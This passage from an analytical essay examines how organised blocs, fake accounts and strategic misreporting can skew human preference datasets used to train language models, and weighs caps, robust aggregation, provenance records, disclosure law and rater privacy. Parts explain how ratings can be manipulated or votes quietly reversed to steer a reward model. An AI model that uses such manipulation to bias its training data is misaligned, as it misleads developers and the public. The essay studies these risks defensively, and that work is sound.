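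With ten votes each, 963 people could have beaten Ukraine in Spain, assuming Ukraine kept all its votes. If Ukraine's supporters had also voted more than ten times each, the new limit would have reduced their total too, and fewer people might have been enough.

The rule on promotion was first tested on 8 May 2026, when the organisers learned that the Israeli entrant, Noam Bettan, had released videos telling people to "vote 10 times for Israel". They formally warned the Israeli broadcaster, as RTÉ's *Eurovision issues formal warning to Israeli broadcaster* (2026) describes. Meanwhile, other countries had begun to mobilise their own emigrants.

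Israel came second again. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Israel received 220 points from the public and the public's top mark in six countries. Ynet's *'Second place is a win for us'* (2026) gives the previous year's figures as 297 points and 13 top marks. The five absent countries could account for at most 60 of the 77 points lost, so Israel must have done somewhat worse elsewhere. The lower limit on votes may have contributed, but so may the song, the warning or rival campaigns. Points are also a poor measure of a bloc's size, because a country's top mark is worth 12 points however large the winner's lead.

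The EBU is now considering a much stricter limit. Aussievision's *Eurovision could introduce major changes to public voting by 2028* (2026) describes a proposal to give each voter a single ballot on which to rank three songs, worth 12, 10 and 8 points. A determined supporter could then give a favourite at most 40% of their points. Broadcasters have until 8 January 2027 to respond. The nearest equivalent for a dataset would be to make contributors rate several topics, so that no one could devote all their ratings to one, such as hens.

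### One person with many accounts

A viewer with two bank cards could probably vote 20 times under Eurovision's new limit. An open dataset with free accounts is easier to cheat, because one person with nine email addresses can pass for the nine people in the table. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur of Microsoft showed in 2002 that such attacks are practically always possible unless a trusted authority vouches for people's identities.

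Stewards can check that each account belongs to a different person in several ways, but the cheap ones are weak. People can rent phone numbers in bulk to receive confirmation codes. Official documents are harder to fake, but hundreds of millions of people have none, and many others would not show a passport to rate chatbot answers. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises and gives each person one digital identity. Authorities in Spain and Kenya have halted its scanning over privacy concerns.

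In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials". A trusted issuer, such as a government, would give each person one credential. The holder could prove to a website that their credential is valid without revealing which one it is. The website would receive a code that stays the same on every visit but can't be matched with the holder's code on other sites. A steward could therefore enforce a limit per person without learning anyone's name.

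A credential shows only that a person exists, and its holder can lend or sell it. If people charged $5 per vote to vote as instructed, 401 votes would cost about $2,000. The charity's members wouldn't need to cheat, because each is a real person with one account.

### The Hugo slates of 2015

The Hugo Awards for science fiction show how much a bloc of real people can achieve when everyone has the same few votes. Paying members of the World Science Fiction Convention choose the winners. In 2015 each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five works with the most nominations became finalists, which members then ranked.

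That year two groups of right-wing campaigners, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, published overlapping slates, or lists of works to nominate. *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) reports that works on the slates initially took all five places in seven of 17 categories. From the Heart of Europe's *E Pluribus Hugo, and other proposals (long post)* estimates that about 15% of voters were enough to take every place.

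The slates succeeded because other people's nominations were scattered. In the novelette category, about 29% of the 1,044 voters mostly followed the slates. Only 24% of the remaining voters nominated any of the five most popular works that weren't on the slates. Raters who compare two answers can't scatter their votes like this, so a bloc has less of an advantage on a single pair. But a bloc can concentrate on one topic, while other raters spread their effort over thousands.

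Members of the convention adopted a new counting rule called E Pluribus Hugo, a play on the American motto "out of many, one". Electowiki's *E Pluribus Hugo* sets out the steps:

1. Each ballot has one point, divided equally among the works on it that are still in the running.
2. Administrators find the two works with the fewest points.
3. They eliminate whichever of the two appears on fewer ballots, then repeat the process until only the finalists remain.

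Suppose 100 people nominate the same slate of five works, and 60 others nominate only one novel outside it. Under the old rule, the novel trails each slate work by 60 nominations to 100. Under the new rule, the novel has 60 points and each slate work has 20, so the slate works are compared with each other first and one is eliminated. The remaining four then have 25 points each. Administrators don't have to decide who belongs to the slate, so the rule affects secret blocs as much as declared ones.

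Quinn and Schneier added imaginary slate voters, who all nominated the same five works, to the real 2014 nominations to see how large a bloc would need to be.

| Finalists the bloc could reliably choose | Share of voters needed under the old rule | Share needed under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10.5% | 26% |
| 4 of 5 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 19% | 54% |

The improvement was smaller on the actual ballots from 2015. The new rule would have removed one slate work from each of six categories and two from each of two others, leaving at least one finalist from outside the slates in every category. Schneier (2016), in *Analyzing EPH*, concluded that the rule "cannot save the Hugos from slate voting" unless more people outside the slates vote. A critic, in 4brad's *Fears confirmed on failure of fix to Hugo awards*, took the test as proof that the remedy had failed. That seems too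 harsh, since the rule is meant to give a bloc its proportional share of finalists, not to exclude it.

The measure passed by 186 votes to 62 in 2015, was ratified in 2016 and was first used in 2017. The Sad Puppies campaign ended that year, so it is hard to tell how the measure would perform against another strong slate.

In 2015 the second vote did more to limit the damage. Members could choose "No Award", and it won five categories, as many as in all previous years of the Hugos combined. The only winner from the slates was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which would probably have been a finalist anyway. For a dataset, a recruited panel could play a similar role by checking topics with declared campaigns.

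### Removing the reward for exaggeration

Counting rules can also discourage raters from lying about their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do.

In one of their examples, the first rater cares only about the price of eggs and the second only about the hens' welfare. Answer A is worth half a point to each of them. Answer B is worth three quarters of a point to the first and nothing to the second. A method that maximises the total chooses A, by 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike welfare information as much as the second likes it, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B. The first rater then gains a quarter of a point and the second loses half a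 point.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two recent methods designed for raters with different preferences are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. In the worst case for one of them, a single strategic rater among k can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something no rater really cares about.

A classic theorem on voting implies that a strategyproof method, in which no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. That rater may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both options may be nearly worthless. In the worst case, a strategyproof method therefore gives k raters at most 1/k of the average benefit that the best possible model would provide, or 1% with 100 raters.

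A partial solution is to use the median, the middle value when the values are in order. Suppose five raters give hen welfare weights of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2. The average is 1.2 and the median is 1. If the last rater gives 100 instead, the average rises to 20.8 but the median stays at 1.

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose first estimates a separate set of weights from each rater's choices, with a margin of error. It then takes the median for each feature of the answers, such as price or welfare information. Finally, it chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

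$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss of average benefit} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater judges. The factors κ and κ* are larger when a rater's comparisons give little information about the relevant features. Lying becomes less worthwhile as each person judges more comparisons. However, adding raters makes the last term larger, and if the number of raters doubles, each must judge four times as many comparisons to keep it the same. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena's visitors had cast fewer than three votes each on average.

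The proofs also assume that a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and that developers can adjust each feature of the model's answers independently. Real language models don't fit this description neatly. More importantly for blocs, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the public. A median limits what one person can gain by exaggerating, but 300 honest newcomers who care about hens, or 300 fake accounts, will still move it.

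A median can also hide a minority's strong interest. In the Pell Grant example, including the information helped students by 3.2 points on average, but four in five lost a point. The median effect is therefore a loss, so a median rule would leave the information out. The guarantee about average benefit holds only if the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, which doesn't happen when a minority has so much more at stake.

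### When the organised raters know more

The most serious objection to caps is that they can silence the only people who understand a subject. ME/CFS, also called chronic fatigue syndrome, is a long-term illness in which exertion can make symptoms worse. In 2007 NICE, which issues health guidance in England, recommended a programme of steadily increasing exercise for some patients. Patients' groups said for years that this harmed people, and NICE withdrew the recommendation in 2021, although some doctors still defend the treatment.

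Suppose 100 visitors who know nothing about the illness compare two answers about exercise. Seventy choose the one that recommends doing a little more each week, which is sensible advice for most people. A patients' charity then openly sends 60 members, who all choose the answer that warns against overexertion. The warning wins by 90 votes to 70. With a 10% cap on topic share, only 11 of the patients' votes count, and the advice to do more wins by 70 to 41. In the idealised case with β at 0.1, the trained model's odds of recommending more exercise are then about 210 to 1.

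Reweighting to match the whole population would reduce the weight of the 60 votes even further, to about one vote, because fewer than one person in a hundred has the illness.

Caps on topic share restrict organised groups most on small subjects, where one group may supply nearly all the ratings because few others are interested. If only five other people had rated answers about Catalan spelling, a 10% cap would not allow a Catalan language association a single vote. Majorities rarely face this problem. The visitors who recommended exercise all made the same mistake, but they did not need to organise, so no steward would count them as a bloc.

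One reply is that the steward should compare a bloc with the people an answer affects, not with the whole population. Patients are most of the people affected by advice about their illness, so they could supply most of the ratings. This would keep the 60 votes, but the steward would have to decide who is affected by each topic. Egg farmers and animal charities would both claim a special stake in answers about hens, and whoever decided would have considerable power over the result.

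A second reply is that votes are the wrong way to settle a medical question. The patients could send the steward a written objection with evidence, and a doctor who knows the illness could check both answers. One good objection would then be enough, even if few people supported it. This works for factual errors but not for differences in values. A small religious community that wants a chatbot to describe its rituals respectfully has no clinical study to cite, and its members' preferences are the relevant evidence.

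Supporters of caps also point out that minorities might still lose without them. Suppose a company that sells exercise programmes pays 500 people who sincerely like exercise to rate the same pair. Without a cap, the patients lose by 570 votes to 90. If the steward caps each bloc at 10%, they still lose, by 82 to 42. The cap prevents a rich opponent from overwhelming the patients, but they need another way to correct the answer.

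A cap, like a declaration, can serve as a warning instead of a reason to delete votes. When a bloc's topic share passes 10%, the steward could hold back the topic until people with direct experience have reviewed the answers. The dataset could still include every vote, with capped weights in a separate column, so developers could compare models trained with and without the cap. But reviews take time and money, so a steward with thousands of topics could afford them for only a few.

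## Can the origin of ratings be recorded without exposing contributors?

A steward can cap a bloc, label its votes or hold back its topic only if the records show which votes belong together. A provenance rule makes the steward record where each judgment came from and pass that record on with the data, whereas a disclosure rule relies on what a campaign's organisers declare. The steward can observe some of this without asking anyone, such as when a vote arrived and how the site chose the prompt. But the more detail a record contains about a vote, the easier it may be to work out who cast it.

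### One vote from the rating evening

Suppose 21 members of the animal charity cast the 401 votes that gave answer B the lead on hens. This record could accompany one of those votes.

| Field | Entry | What a trainer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater code | R-4821, the same on all this person's votes | count or limit votes per person |
| Recruitment channel | the charity's sign-up link | compare these raters with visitors who came by themselves |
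| Sponsor | batch code C-17, which leads to the charity's declaration | remove the whole bloc |
| Date | 12 March 2026 | look for sudden surges on one topic |
| Assignment rule | the rater chose the topic | compare these votes with votes on prompts the site assigned at random |
| Tool | website; no AI help declared | set aside votes that software cast or suggested |

If the dataset's steward gives a charity its own sign-up link, the site can fill in the channel and batch code automatically. A group that wants to hide its involvement will use the ordinary front page, so an empty sponsor field should read "none declared" rather than "none".

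The assignment rule matters because a steward can tilt a result by choosing who judges what. It also helps with blocs, because their members can concentrate on a topic such as hens only if they can choose it. The date needs less detail than the steward has. A time to the second would help detect automated voting, but it would also help a government match a vote to someone's internet connection.

With these records, a developer can measure the bloc's effect by training one model on all 2,401 votes about hens and another without batch C-17. In the idealised case with β at 0.1 and even starting odds, the first model gives answer B half the time and the second gives it 2% of the time. To check that the change comes from whose votes are missing and not from how many, the developer can train a third model without 401 hen votes picked at random. It would usually give B about 40% to 60% of the time.

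Training runs also differ by chance, so the developer would have to repeat each one. Repeating them is expensive for a large model, but a small reward model would probably give a fair indication. The developer can run the same test on people who declared nothing, such as all those whose accounts first appeared on 12 March and rated only hens. The result would show how much their ratings affected the model, but not whether anyone had organised them.

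### What current datasets carry

These tests would not work on HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022. Zhang and colleagues list it as having 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each, with no indication of who made each one. If one prolific rater had a fixed view about hens, no outsider could find and remove that person's comparisons.

Newer recruited-panel datasets carry much more.

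| Field | Community Alignment | CoVal |
|---|---|---|
| Rater code | yes | yes |
| Traits | age, gender, education, politics, ethnicity, country | age, gender, education, country, use of AI and concern about it |
| Written reasons | for 44% of comparisons | for every ranking |
| Date | which of two collection waves | not in the records |
| Assignment | whether the opening prompt was written in advance | not in the records |
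| Sponsor or channel | not in the records | not in the records |

Community Alignment's raters were told to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details so that the data "cannot be traced back to any individual". This seems to promise more privacy than the release provides, because each rater has a code that links all their conversations (249 for the most active rater) and is listed with their politics and ethnicity. In practice, the release resembles CoVal, which also uses codes in place of names. OpenAI withheld the CoVal participants' descriptions of themselves and asks users of the data not to try to identify anyone.

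Neither dataset has much need for a sponsor field yet, because one company paid for each dataset and the entry would be the same in every row. The field becomes necessary when a developer merges several datasets, or when anyone can contribute. Letting anyone contribute also makes the rater code less reliable. The French government's arena requires no account, so its steward could at best recognise a returning browser, and one person may use several browsers.

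A field recording the origin of ratings is useful only if it is kept when the dataset is copied, and evidence from licence information suggests it often won't be. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the sources of AI training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, licence information was missing more than 70% of the time, and the error rate for licences was above 50%. In a later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, fewer than a third had restrictive licences, although over 80% of the content they drew on carried a ban on commercial use, so restrictions had been dropped along the way.

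The audits did not test whether sponsors' names or rater codes survive. But a licence is a single standard entry for a whole dataset, and ignoring it can lead to a lawsuit. A batch code on 401 rows has neither advantage. A steward could make the code more likely to survive by putting it inside each row's identifier, which developers need to keep track of their data, instead of in a separate column that they can delete without noticing.

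### Finding preferences without knowing the raters

A developer can learn a good deal from a dataset that has lost its records, or never had any. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that needs only the answers and the votes. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and gives it a name, such as "uses emojis". The last step estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning:

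$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell)$$

Here z_j measures how much more of feature j answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in their lengths. A positive b_j means that raters tend to choose answers with the feature, after allowing for length. Across seven datasets, the features captured about two thirds of what a full reward model could predict beyond chance.

The method can find a strong preference without revealing where it came from. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read examples, these answers seemed to have lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Three quarters of the raters also placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers needed both the text and the record of raters' politics to make this explanation convincing,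 since someone who saw only the figure might suspect an oil company's campaign. A reward model could still learn to mark sustainability down where it is relevant.

Rater codes also let a steward distinguish a steady minority from a whole population that occasionally makes an unusual choice. Most people in Community Alignment disliked answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. A bloc is also a steady minority, so a steward who deletes the codes loses one of the better ways to notice it.

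Movva and colleagues also tested how changing the votes behind a preference affects a reward model. On Arena, an answer that refused the user's request was 31 points less likely to win, and many of the refused requests were harmful. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills.

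This is the closest published test to removing a bloc and retraining, but it selected votes by content, not by rater. It also reversed votes, which shifts the balance twice as far as deleting them. The method would probably miss a small bloc, because it uses only 32 features to cover a whole dataset and hen welfare is unlikely to get its own feature.

The experiment improved safety, but a developer with other aims could use the same technique to reverse every vote for hen welfare, and the raters would never know. A provenance record should therefore also show later changes and keep the original vote beside the new one.

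### What California and the EU require

Two laws now make AI companies publish something about their training data. Neither would reveal a bloc inside a preference dataset.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, a developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets before it offers a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 required topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number and kinds of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains personal information. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

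A developer can cover the topics very broadly. OpenAI's summary treats its systems together and sorts the data into groups such as public material, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. If the charity's members had rated answers for OpenAI, the summary would not distinguish their votes from the rest of the last group. Even a developer who named the dataset would not have to say who had contributed to it. The law applies to people who build or substantially modify AI systems, so a steward who only publishes ratings appears to have no duty under it.

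xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, an article from an association of privacy professionals. A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, so the duty remains in force. Meanwhile, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from an advocacy group that supports the law, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies already working to comply.

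xAI and California disagree about how much detail a state can demand. According to Popular AI, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, while California replies that it wants only general descriptions. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief supporting the state, which argues that the public needs this information because a few large companies control what anyone knows about their systems. The trade-secret argument is weaker for open preference datasets, since rivals can already download them. A developer who listed the batch codes in its training data would reveal only which public datasets it had chosen.

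The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models. The European Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. The Commission's template for the summary covers every stage of training, including training on human preferences, so it also applies to ratings.

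The obstacle is size, because the template asks companies to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used of that type, such as text. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A preference dataset of 200,000 comparisons, at 1,000 tokens each, has 200 million tokens, so it would need to be 1,500 times larger before the developer had to name it. Smaller datasets need only a general description. Volume is a sensible measure for a summary written largely with copyright holders in mind, but it is a poor measure of influence, because a small set of ratings can change how a model uses the rest of its training data.

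### The case for anonymity

In 1956 Alabama tried to stop the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the country's leading black civil rights organisation, from operating in the state, and demanded its records. The association handed over most of them, including its officers' names, but refused to name its ordinary members. A state court fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the US Supreme Court unanimously sided with the association. Previously identified members had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence, and the court reasoned that people would stop joining if the state could force the association to name them.

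The ruling restrains governments, so a private steward could still ask every rater for a name. But the same fear would keep people away from a dataset. A gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality may not want to leave a record that he preferred the answer accepting it. Since March 2022, Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the army. A rater in Moscow who prefers the answer that calls the invasion of Ukraine a war has good reason to keep her name off that rating. If people like these stay away, the ratings on such questions will come mostly from people the government has no wish to punish, and the dataset will over-represent them in the way the third view condemns.

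Repressive governments benefit from anonymity too. Officials who tell 1,000 employees to rate answers about the war would also want to hide who the raters are. If a steward removes all trace of where ratings came from, this protects the woman in Moscow but also conceals that the employees' ratings were coordinated.

Replacing names with codes does not guarantee anonymity. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches. Raters who write their own prompts take a similar risk, since a few questions about their illness, employer and town may be enough to identify them.

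Demographic traits can also identify contributors. CoVal had ten participants in Japan and eight in Switzerland. Someone who knew that a colleague in Switzerland had taken part might need only her age group and gender to find her participant code, and could then read her views on beef, illegal immigration and anything else she had rated. But reweighting a dataset to match the public requires these same traits.

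### Publishing less about each person

One compromise is to give each rater a different code for each topic. A developer could still see that 21 people cast the 401 votes on hens, and could limit how much each person's votes counted, but nobody could link those people's votes on hens to their votes on abortion. However, the developer could no longer tell whether the same group had also organised on eggs, beef and dairy. The steward could keep a record of which codes belong to the same person and check such cases itself.

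Another option is to publish the sponsor's name but not the raters' names, much as the NAACP disclosed its officers' names but withheld those of its members. This works well for the animal charity, because a developer needs only the batch code to remove the bloc's ratings and retrain.

Batch codes work less well when contact with the sponsor is dangerous. If a group of Russian exiles recruits raters inside the country, a row that gives both the group's batch code and the rater's location could help the police. The steward could leave out the location, or combine several small campaigns under one code so that no batch has fewer than, say, 50 people. Developers could then remove those campaigns only together. That minimum would also require combining the charity's 21 members with other raters, even though they were enough to change the result, so a steward might apply it only to groups that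 can show a real risk to their members.

Some donors also want protection. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their main donors' names, even though the state had promised to keep them confidential. A steward isn't bound by this decision either, and can refuse bulk ratings from a group that won't say who is paying. The group can still argue its case in public, where readers can judge it.

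A third approach is to keep the full records private and publish only totals. Even a total can reveal something about one person if somebody compares it before and after that person joins. Differential privacy, a technique from 2006, prevents this by adding random noise. Suppose nobody may cast more than m votes on a topic. The steward adds noise to the bloc's count from a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak, the Laplace distribution, whose typical size is

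$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon}$$

A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. With ε at 1, including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any published count by a factor of at most about 2.7. If m is 20, the published count would typically be about 20 votes away from the true 401. That would shift the bloc's topic share of 16.7% by less than one percentage point, so the count would be accurate enough to warn developers. But they couldn't use it to remove the votes, because they would need the rows to do that.

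The steward could let an independent auditor retrain a small model on the steward's computers, with and without each suspected bloc's ratings, and publish the difference. The auditor could also check the assignment rule for favouritism by the steward. The audit's reliability depends on who picks the auditor, because one whom the steward pays and can dismiss has a reason not to look hard.

Private records can also leak. In the Californian donor case, the state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms on its website. A court or police force could order a steward to hand over its records, and a promise to raters would not necessarily prevent this. The surest protection is to delete the link between rater codes and email addresses once the checks for duplicate accounts are finished. The steward then couldn't identify R-4821 even under a court order, but it also couldn't use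 her email address to find her votes if she later asked for their removal.
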